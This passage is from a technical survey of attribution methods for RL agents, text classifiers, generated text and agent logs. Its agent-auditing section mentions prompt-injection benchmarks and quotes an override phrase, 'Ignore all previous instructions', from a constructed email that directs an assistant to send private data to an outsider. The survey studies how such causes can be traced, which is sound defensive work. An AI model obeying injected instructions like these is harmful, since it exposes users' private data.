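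A blur map shows how the network's output changes now, but not whether a different action would have led to a better or worse result. The performance target accounts for later consequences by letting the game continue. Beechey and colleagues remove features whenever the agent is in the state they want to explain, let it follow its normal policy everywhere else, and measure the return. This requires a simulator or a good model of the environment.

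The policy also determines which states the agent sees, and this can change the explanation of an action even when the action stays the same. In another of their grid games, the agent should move east from the first square and north from every other square. A good agent never enters the other square in the first square's column, so knowing the column is enough to choose east. If an agent did visit that other square, where it should move north, the column alone would not determine the action. The column's score for moving east from the first square would therefore differ between the two agents, even though both make that move.

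### A game machine with known wiring

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a trained policy unless they planted the evidence it uses. The policy is only half of the system, and *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) provides a known mechanism for the other half, the game machine. It presents two versions of the Atari 2600 rebuilt in software that can compute gradients. On all 64 games tested, both versions produced exactly the same memory contents and screen pixels as a standard emulator.

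A real console works with bits and yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradient. The rebuilt machine therefore pairs each such decision with a smooth approximation:

$$\text{output} = \text{soft} + \operatorname{sg}(\text{hard} - \text{soft})$$

Here "hard" is the exact value, "soft" is its smooth approximation, and sg marks the expression in brackets as a constant when gradients are computed. The output is therefore exact, but the gradient comes from the approximation. It is called a surrogate gradient because it is not the derivative of the real machine.

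Maier and colleagues demonstrated this with Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon sideways. An ordinary gradient from the screen back to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number, so a heatmap based on it would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. After they added a smooth approximation of the cannon's position, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. In the opposite direction, from the cannon back to the joystick, the effect on moving the cannon right was +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and zero for "up" and "down", which matches how the joystick controls the cannon.

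Researchers can use the console to check whether an attribution correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick, a byte of memory or a byte of the game's program. The experiment contains no learned agent, so it cannot validate a map of why an agent pressed "right". Maier and colleagues state this limit and do not rank attribution methods.

Even for the machine itself, an incorrect attribution could come from the surrogate gradient rather than the method being tested. The Space Invaders result also depended on adding the surrogate gradient in the right place, which the researchers could do because they already knew where the gradient was blocked. If researchers connect a policy to the console, they could trace gradients from a later screen back through the game to an earlier action, but they would still know the correct attribution only for the game's part of that path.

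## Explaining text classifiers and generated text

Text poses the same difficulty as the rebuilt game console, which needed smooth approximations because its parts change in whole steps. A language model reads tokens, and there is no input halfway between "good" and "bad", so a word has no gradient. Gradients exist only for the numbers in each token's embedding, so the user has to combine the scores for those numbers into one score per token.

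The choice of reduction can determine which word ranks first. Suppose each embedding has only three numbers. The word "superb" has embedding (1, 2, 0) and gradient (3, −3, 1), and "film" has embedding (1, 0, 1) and gradient (1, 1, 1).

| Reduction | "superb" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 7 | 3 |
| L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 1 |
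| Dot product with the embedding | −3 | 2 |

Both norms rank "superb" first. The mean ranks "film" first because the large positive and negative entries for "superb" cancel. Norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a label, but the dot product (gradient times input) can.

### No word means "nothing"

Text has no token that represents absence in the way a black pixel roughly does in an image. Perturbation methods therefore replace a word with a zero vector, a mask token, a padding token or the token for unknown words, or they delete it. Deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. If "film" is deleted instead, the sentence becomes ungrammatical, and the model's output may change only for that reason.

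*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits faithfulness into two conditions. Attribution scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Gradient methods fail the first condition because a tiny change to an embedding is unlike removing a word. Perturbation methods fail the second unless the training inputs included the same replacements.

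One way to avoid choosing a blank is to average over every token that could have stood in the same place, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do. If p is the prompt, r the response and p₋ᵢ the prompt with token i unknown, the score is

$$a_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_v \Pr(r \mid p_{-i},\, v)\;\Pr(v \mid p_{-i})}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary. The language model itself supplies the probability of each replacement, through Bayes' rule.

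Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9. Given only the rest of the prompt, the model assigns probability 0.5 to "France" and 0.5 to other countries, for which the probability of "Paris" is 0.01. The denominator is then 0.455, and the score for "France" is 0.68. If an earlier sentence had made "France" 99% likely, the score would be about 0.01. Like leave-one-out, the method gives a low score to a word that the rest of the text already implies. An exact calculation also requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary, and the published evaluation covers only seven prompts.

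### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard removal tests for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted label given the text x, let r be the rationale (the extract offered as grounds for the prediction), and let x∖r be the text without it. Then

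$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is how much it drops when only the rationale is kept. A good rationale therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a review calls a film both superb and wonderful, and a model labels it positive with probability 0.95. If the probability is 0.94 with "superb" alone and 0.93 with "superb" removed, the rationale "superb" has a sufficiency of 0.01 and a comprehensiveness of 0.02. The word is enough to support the prediction, but the rationale omits other evidence that could support it alone.

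A rationale containing the whole text always has a perfect sufficiency score of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness score. Each score is therefore comparable only between rationales of similar length.

The benchmark also measures how far rationales overlap with the passages that people marked, which DeYoung and colleagues treat as a test of plausibility.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens, absent from the original data, into film reviews and online comments so that the correct attributions would be known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes three kinds of shortcut: one token determines the label, one token determines the label only if another invented token is also present, or the order of two tokens determines the label. The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger.

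Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new shortcut examples correctly, while models trained on the original data labelled 50% correctly, no better than chance. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the shortcut tokens that a method placed at the top of its ranking. The table shows results for BERT and an LSTM on SST-2, a set of short film reviews.

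| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
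| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the same gradients scored 0.99 when the researchers took the norm and 0.41 when they took the mean. Using the L1 or L2 norm made no difference. Bastings and colleagues think taking the mean also explains why gradients and integrated gradients found a single planted token only 12 to 13% of the time in other work.

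The network mattered just as much. Gradient times input was perfect on the LSTM for single tokens but among the worst methods on BERT. On two-token shortcuts, the gradient norm did well on BERT but poorly on the LSTM, where its precision of about 0.5 suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. Testing it only on single tokens would not have revealed this failure.

LIME usually did better on BERT when it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token, which fine-tuning on the task never uses. This fits Hase and colleagues' argument that a model's response to a token it wasn't trained on is weak evidence of what it learned from the data.

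Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple word combinations that determine BERT's label. The result supports the recommendation only for that task. A norm can't show which label a word favours, and a network may process a rare, decisive token quite differently from ordinary evidence spread over a review.

### Masking, retraining and masking again

Redundancy can make a faithful map fail the ROAR test. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", the map may highlight only "great", and a model retrained without that word can still use "liked". In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) therefore mask the highest-scored 10% of tokens, retrain, score the remaining tokens with the new model, mask another 10%, and so on. A method passes if masking the tokens it scores highest lowers accuracy significantly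 more than masking random tokens.

The researchers tested attention weights, gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using an LSTM and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. No method was consistently best, and each one's faithfulness depended on both the task and the model. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and were rarely worth it. On long hospital records that repeated many facts, gradients passed the faithfulness test only when the researchers recomputed the scores.

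Recomputing solves the redundancy problem but makes the test's results harder to interpret. After the first round, every ranking comes from a newly trained model, so a good result describes the method applied to a chain of about ten models, whereas the original ROAR test took all its scores from one. The positions of the masks may also reveal the label, as they did in photographs.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids retraining by fine-tuning the model on masked text from the start. The tester can then repeatedly mask text and recompute the attributions with a single model, checking at each step that the masked text still resembles the training data. This is a cleaner test, but like Hase and colleagues' remedy, it does not help with a model already in use.

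### Scores from different models

Researchers often use removal scores to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies at leading venues that did so, and showed that the comparison can mislead. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the output as the tester removes the N words one by one:

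$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without its first } i \text{ words})\big]$$

Edin and colleagues define comprehensiveness as an average taken while removing words in order from the highest score to the lowest. Their "sufficiency" is the same average with words removed from the lowest score to the highest, which differs from DeYoung and colleagues' definition of sufficiency.

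Each model limits how high or low this average can go. The table uses their four small models, with every input set to 1 and absent inputs set to 0. The last two columns show the result for a ranking by exact Shapley values.

| Model | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Shapley ranking | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
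| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The attributions for the first two models are equally correct, yet one scores 0.75 and the other 0.90, because the second model relies on fewer inputs. The proposed correction subtracts the lowest possible score and divides by the range:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

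On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one trained model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Hase and colleagues had already found such a gap between ordinary models and models trained on altered text.

Normalising changed the order of models much more than the order of methods. The rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods on the five main datasets. For models it was between 0.25 and 0.93. Someone who only compares methods on one model can probably skip normalising, which saves time. Finding the normalisation limits exactly requires trying every order of removal, and even an approximate search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT.

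Large differences remained after normalising. The best method's comprehensiveness on long reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that do not fit the assumptions behind attribution methods. A normalised score below 1 also need not mean that the attribution is wrong. For the model in the last row of the table, removing one input from each pair does the most damage, but Shapley values correctly give x₁ and x₂ equal credit and rank both first.

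### From one label to a generated answer

A generated response consists of many outputs instead of one, and its log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \Pr(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \Pr(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The user can attribute one token, one sentence or the whole response, and the result depends on which they choose. For example, if a name takes two tokens, the first makes the second almost certain. An attribution for the second token will therefore mostly credit the first, and will not explain why the model generated that name.

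Context attribution scores parts of the prompt for their contribution to a chosen part of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the term in 2024 with ContextCite, a method that works much like LIME. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the prompt, records how probable the original response remains, and fits a sparse linear model whose coefficients are the scores. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores for passages of the prompt with much less computation, for example by reusing stored results and using a smaller model in place of the large one. Both methods estimate how probable the same wording would be without a passage, but they do not show what the model would have written instead.

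### Credit that passes through earlier sentences

When a model writes out its reasoning, its final answer may depend on the prompt mainly through the sentences it wrote earlier. Many context attribution methods apply an ordinary attribution method to the answer, then keep the scores for the prompt and discard those for the earlier sentences. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) propose CAGE, a method that passes the discarded scores back to the prompt.

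It starts by applying any attribution method to each generated sentence in turn, scoring everything that came before it. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1 for each sentence. The results form a matrix A, in which A_ij is the influence of sentence j on sentence i. Adding up the influence along every path gives

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

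where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence runs only from earlier sentences to later ones.

Suppose a prompt says Ann has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and she gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The first generated sentence draws equally on the first two facts in the prompt. The second gets 0.6 of its influence from the first generated sentence and 0.4 from the statement that Ann gives away 2 pens.

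| Prompt sentence | Direct score for the answer | CAGE score for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has 3 boxes | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Each holds 4 pens | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| She gives away 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The direct scores miss two of the three facts needed for the answer. Walker and Ewetz tested whether this happens with real models by adding irrelevant sentences to school math problems. They measured coverage, which is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. They also computed the area under a deletion curve. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Context length probing measures how much the model's whole output distribution shifts when a sentence is missing, and ReAGent replaces words with another model's predictions.

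| Underlying method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion area, direct | Deletion area, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.257 | 0.229 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.518 | 0.621 | 0.268 | 0.239 |
| Context length probing | 0.411 | 0.483 | 0.233 | 0.208 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 | 0.437 | 0.283 | 0.204 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.289 | 0.213 |

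Across four models, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. It reduced the deletion area in all 40 comparisons on the mathematics problems, by 16% on average. It also did so in all 40 comparisons reported for the larger models on two other tasks, by 11% on average. Each comparison keeps the underlying method the same, so these results are good evidence that the discarded credit contained useful information.

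The best underlying method depends on the test. With CAGE, the two tests' rankings of the five methods have a correlation of −0.6. The deletion test replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as the sentence replacement method does, so it may favour that method and similar ones. Coverage instead favours methods that spread credit evenly. If only two sentences matter and a method gives them 80% and 20% of the credit, both fall outside the permitted range and coverage is zero, even though those two sentences received all the credit.

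CAGE also makes simplifying assumptions that can misplace credit. Scaling every row to sum to 1 makes a sentence that barely depends on earlier text look as dependent as any other, and setting negative scores to zero hides evidence against an answer. However, the researchers found that dropping the scaling or allowing negative values made the results substantially worse. CAGE also treats each generated sentence as a single unit, so it can credit facts the answer doesn't use. If a sentence states how many pens Ann and Bob each have, and the answer uses only Ann's number, CAGE still passes credit back to the facts about both.

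### Keeping the same amount of text

Some newer tests for generated text avoid dividing words sharply into removed and kept. In a soft version of the sufficiency test, the tester keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero. The result is the share of the damage from zeroing every embedding that this avoids. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method that assigns higher scores keeps more words, so it can get a better result without ranking the words any better. They measured this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's internal representation to zero.

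| Method | Average number of words kept | Original soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second, which is a clear sign that the test was measuring the amount of text. The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the m scores have the same average π for every method:

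$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 keep 1.8 words on average, while their squares, 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, keep 1.34. Both sets rank the words in the same order, and the correction turns them into the same probabilities. The tester repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and computes the area under the resulting curve.

With the amount of text fixed, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, and no single method led. The corrected comprehensiveness test distinguished the methods much less clearly. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but on SST-2 random scores came first for one model and second for the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't determine whether the models need that much context to do the task or the methods put their top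 few words in the wrong order.

### Why this word and not another

A further problem with explaining a single generated token is that much of the evidence for it would also support many other tokens. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the example prompt "Can you stop the dog from". The word "from" makes almost any verb ending in "-ing" likely. Suppose it adds 3 to the raw scores, or logits, of both "barking" and "crying", while "dog" adds 2 to "barking" alone. If the target is the logit of "barking", "from" ranks first. If the target is contrastive, the logit of "barking" minus the logit of "crying", "from" scores 0 and "dog" scores 2.

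Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had proposed such comparisons for text classifiers. In generation, the difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 1 means that one token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this target to study why small Qwen3 models failed at instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. For each failure, four language models proposed candidates for the first wrong token, and people checked them. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have put the model back on a correct path, and applied AttnLRP to the difference between the two tokens' logits.

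Only 17 to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, had a clear wrong token and a clear alternative, so most never reached the last step. For about two thirds of the failures they examined on instruction and tool tasks, the researchers found no token that would have prevented the failure. The method therefore suits errors caused by one word and does not cover failures that build up over several steps.

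In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues could see a likely cause in the heatmap. The most common one was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In one case, the smallest model used a comma despite being told not to. The word "commas" in the prompt clearly counted against using a comma in a larger model, but not in this one.

Tracing relevance from layer to layer left many mathematics errors unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then chose the digit 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt causes a mistake in arithmetic, and the calculation may be visible only in individual units of the network. In another case, most of the relevance came from the special token that marks the beginning of the text. The heatmaps exclude such tokens when scaling the scores, so a user who saw only the heatmap would not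 have known this.

The explanations that seemed clear should also be treated with caution. Two people sorted the cases by eye and at first agreed on the type of failure in only 39 to 58% of them. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83% of a further set of programming cases. The researchers also found that scores became more negative in larger models and took this as evidence of genuine improvement. But the larger models usually preferred the correct token, which makes the target negative. Because the scores roughly add up to the target, they must become more negative too, whatever the reason for the improvement.

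A separate test on 60 failures gives firmer evidence about the methods. The researchers masked the highest-scored tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures in which the wrong token lost first place |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues call the difference between the two forms of relevance propagation marginal. Both clearly beat the gradient, perhaps partly because their scores are signed. If the gradient scores are norms, their ranking mixes words that support the error with words that oppose it, and masking an opposing word makes the error more likely. The test doesn't include a random ranking for comparison, so we can't tell how many tokens random masking would need. A model can also switch from one wrong token to another.

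### Rankings that conflict

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scored tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token, then repeated the test with all the other tokens zeroed instead. The table shows the average probability with the other tokens zeroed minus the average with the highest-scored tokens zeroed, in percentage points, so higher is better.

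| Method | Completing facts | Answering questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged over the network | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The gradient did worse than random scores on two of the three tasks, although its norm had found planted shortcuts in BERT almost perfectly. Those two studies used different models, evidence and tests, so their results need not contradict each other. The conflict with Huang and Chan is harder to explain, because they also used Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews and zeroed embeddings, yet in their corrected sufficiency test the gradient beat random scores on the reviews with both of their models. Jantsch and colleagues still differ from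 them in keeping a fixed number of top tokens, which depends only on the ranking, while Huang and Chan keep tokens at random with probabilities based on the scores. Jantsch and colleagues also track one token's probability rather than the whole output distribution.

Attention weights, which several earlier studies had judged unreliable as explanations, beat integrated gradients on all three tasks in the table. In Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test, last-layer attention did slightly worse than integrated gradients on one model and slightly better on the other.

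CAGE, Grad-ELLM and layer-wise target propagation each came first on at least one measure in the paper that introduced them, but the researchers had an interest in promoting their own methods. The comparison by Tan and colleagues is less prone to this bias because they invented none of the three methods they tested, but it covers only 60 failures of small models. Gradients and relevance propagation require access to a model's weights, so outside users can't repeat any of these comparisons on the strongest commercial models.

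## Tracing an agent's action back through its log

When an agent is built on a commercial model, its log may be the only evidence available to explain its actions. The log, or trajectory, records the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and actions in order. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and it also sends the user's home address to a stranger, an attribution method should show whether that action came from the user's request, a stored memory or a line in the email.

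An investigator picks one recorded action as the target, and the method ranks the components before it, each usually a message or a tool call with its result. Most methods explain the log-probability of that exact action, which a language model can compute without generating new text.

### Two ways to score a component

Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the components in order, and let y be the recorded action that follows component t − 1. Incremental gain shows the model the log one component at a time and credits each component with the rise in the action's log-probability when it appears:

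$$g_i = \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_i) - \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Leave-one-out gives the model everything before the action and then deletes one component:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}) - \log p(y \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1} \text{ without } c_i)\Big]$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the action. Dividing by it makes scores comparable between short and long actions, but doesn't change the ranking for any one action.

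Shapley values average a component's credit over every order of arrival. Incremental gain uses only the chronological order, and leave-one-out gives each component the credit it would get if it arrived last. Incremental gain and leave-one-out can disagree badly when a log contains repeated content.

Suppose a customer gives an order number, a lookup tool returns a record containing the same number, and the customer then confirms that they want to cancel. The agent calls the cancellation tool with that number. Before the customer says anything, the probability of this exact call is 0.000001, because the model would have to guess the number. The table uses invented probabilities and leaves out the division by |y|.

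| Component | Probability of the call after this component | Incremental gain | Probability with only this component deleted | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gives the order number | 0.02 | 9.9 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Lookup returns the same number | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Customer confirms the cancellation | 0.90 | 3.4 | 0.03 | 3.4 |

Leave-one-out gives both mentions of the number a score near zero, because the model can read it from whichever copy remains. Deleting both might lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.00001, a drop of 11.4 in log-probability. An investigator who suspects repetition can search the log for the value and delete every copy at once.

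Incremental gain credits the customer's message, which is correct if the question is where the number first appeared. But the agent may have copied the number from the lookup, which is closer to the action. Incremental gain would favour the first mention either way, because it raised the probability before the lookup happened.

It can also underrate early causes in long tasks, because it measures how likely the action is as the next step. For example, a request that eventually leads to a cancellation may get little credit for it if the obvious next step after the request is a lookup.

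### Eight constructed cases

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, use incremental gain to find the most influential components and then score the sentences inside them. If h is the log up to and including the chosen component, and s is one of its sentences, they compute

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(y \mid h) - \log p(y \mid h \setminus s), \qquad \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(y \mid s) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

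and add the two. Drop is leave-one-out for a sentence, and Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action on its own. They resemble the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for text classifiers. In the sum, the term for the full log cancels:

$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(y \mid s) - \log p(y \mid h \setminus s)$$

The score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This helps when the log repeats information, because a sentence containing the order number still makes the call more likely on its own. However, a single sentence without instructions or a list of tools is an odd input for an agent, so part of the score may reflect how the model responds to strange text.

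Qian and colleagues built eight logs to test the method. In one, they told a financial assistant to be extremely frugal. The user ignored its advice, bought an expensive gaming laptop, and reported that the laptop had helped them earn $800. The assistant then recommended a $1,000 chair. The method scored the user's report highest of all the components, and the sentences about money scored highest within that report. In another log, an email contained hidden instructions to send private data to an outsider. The sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" scored highest.

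To measure accuracy, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences that all five had marked. Hit@1, the share of cases in which the top-ranked item is correct, was 0.94 for Drop plus Hold and 0.81 for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These figures match 15/16 and 13/16 after rounding, so if there were 16 scored components, Drop plus Hold led by two. Gradient methods ran out of memory on the longer logs.

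One strength of the study is that the same model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, produced the logs and supplied the probabilities, so the scores describe the model that acted. But the five people who marked the sentences could see only the text, and the researchers kept the sentences on which all five agreed, which were also the most obvious ones.

### When the cause is several steps back

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, with 1,351 logs. Some come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, and the rest from two parts of Agent3Sigma, a security benchmark with longer conversations and real tools. The targets are 409 actions that carried out the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. Each log has one component labelled as the primary cause. Language models helped to write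 and check these labels, and people reviewed them.

Leave-one-out had a higher overall Hit@1 than incremental gain (0.537 against 0.369). It also scored higher on unsafe actions (0.541 against 0.341) and on refusals (0.697 against 0.154). Incremental gain scored higher on actions that carried out the task (0.621 against 0.372). These actions were the hardest of the three kinds for leave-one-out, although Chen and colleagues call them consistently easier to attribute.

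Most of the pattern depends on how far the labelled cause is from the action.

| Target | Position of the labelled cause | Logs | Incremental gain, Hit@1 | Leave-one-out, Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task action | just before the action | 117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Task action | further back | 292 | 0.469 | 0.120 |
| Unsafe action | just before the action | 189 | 0.413 | 0.852 |
| Unsafe action | further back | 342 | 0.301 | 0.368 |
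| Refusal | just before the action | 205 | 0.180 | 0.946 |
| Refusal | further back | 204 | 0.127 | 0.446 |

Across the three kinds of target combined, leave-one-out finds 92% of the causes that come just before the action and 30% of those further back. Incremental gain finds 45% and 32%. Leave-one-out's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the causes just before the action.

A rule that always picks the previous component, regardless of the text, would be right in every adjacent case and no others. Its overall Hit@1 would be 0.379, slightly higher than that of incremental gain. The perfect scores in the first row also mean little, because those logs usually had only the system message and the user's request before the action.

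Leave-one-out's score of 0.120 is worse than random guessing would achieve if only a system message preceded the labelled cause. In those 292 logs, the cause came about four components before the action on average, so a random guess among about five components would be right roughly one time in five. Leave-one-out must therefore have systematically ranked other components above the cause. Redundancy would explain this, because an agent's later reasoning and tool calls often restate the request, so deleting the original changes little. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they say that the components in between are plausible competing explanations.

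Some of the logs of unsafe actions have labels for the intermediate steps. An attack chain is the steps by which a malicious influence spread through the conversation, and an execution chain is the steps by which the agent carried out the harm. Leave-one-out was better than incremental gain at finding execution chains in all three sets of logs. In AgentDojo, for example, its top three components included 80% of the labelled steps on average, compared with 42% for incremental gain. Incremental gain was better at finding attack chains in both parts of Agent3Sigma, though one part had only 12 logs with attack chains. Investigators may therefore need one method to find out how an attacker gained influence and another to find out how the agent did the damage.

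### Asking about one part of an action

A tool call can combine several decisions. When a customer-service agent cancels a reservation, the company's policy and the customer's consent may explain why it chose to cancel, while an earlier message explains which reservation number it used. A single ranking for the whole call mixes these explanations.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that ranks the parts of a log according to the investigator's question about an action. Its benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions of four kinds: which policy governed the action, where a value in it came from, how an earlier failure led to it, and what caused unsafe behaviour. The logs come from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Most of them record the actions of GPT-4.1, whose weights are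 not public.

Their method therefore uses a small open model, called a proxy, to read the log. The proxy sees the log followed by a choice between the recorded action and an alternative, labelled A and B. The alternative removes whatever the question is about. For a question about a ZIP code, it is an action that does not commit to that ZIP code. The target is contrastive:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M^{(A)} + M^{(B)}\big)$$

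where M is the logit for the recorded action's label minus the logit for the other label. Averaging over both ways of assigning the labels reduces any preference the proxy has for the letter A or B. The score of component j is then

$$\sigma_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}} \sum_{i \in c_j} \left\| \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} \right\|_1 \exp\!\left(\frac{R_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The sum runs over the component's n_j tokens, and e_i is the embedding of token i. R_i measures how similar that embedding is to the average embedding of the words in the question, and τ controls how much this similarity counts.

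Dividing by the square root of the token count stops long components from ranking first just because they are long. Suppose a tool result has 400 tokens with a gradient norm of 0.01 each, and a user message has 25 tokens with 0.1 each. The plain sums are 4 and 2.5, so the tool result ranks first. Dividing by the square roots, 20 and 5, gives 0.2 and 0.5, which puts the user message first. Dividing by the full token count would penalize long components more, but it would hide a few important words in a long document.

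The table shows the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct source) on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions. Each of the last three rows adds one step to the row above it.

| Method | Uses the question | Qwen3.5-2B as proxy | Granite 3.3-2B as proxy | SmolLM3-3B as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental gain | no | 0.438 | 0.234 | 0.307 |
| Leave-one-out | no | 0.564 | 0.448 | 0.460 |
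| ContextCite | no | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Gradients, summed | no | 0.409 | 0.477 | 0.448 |
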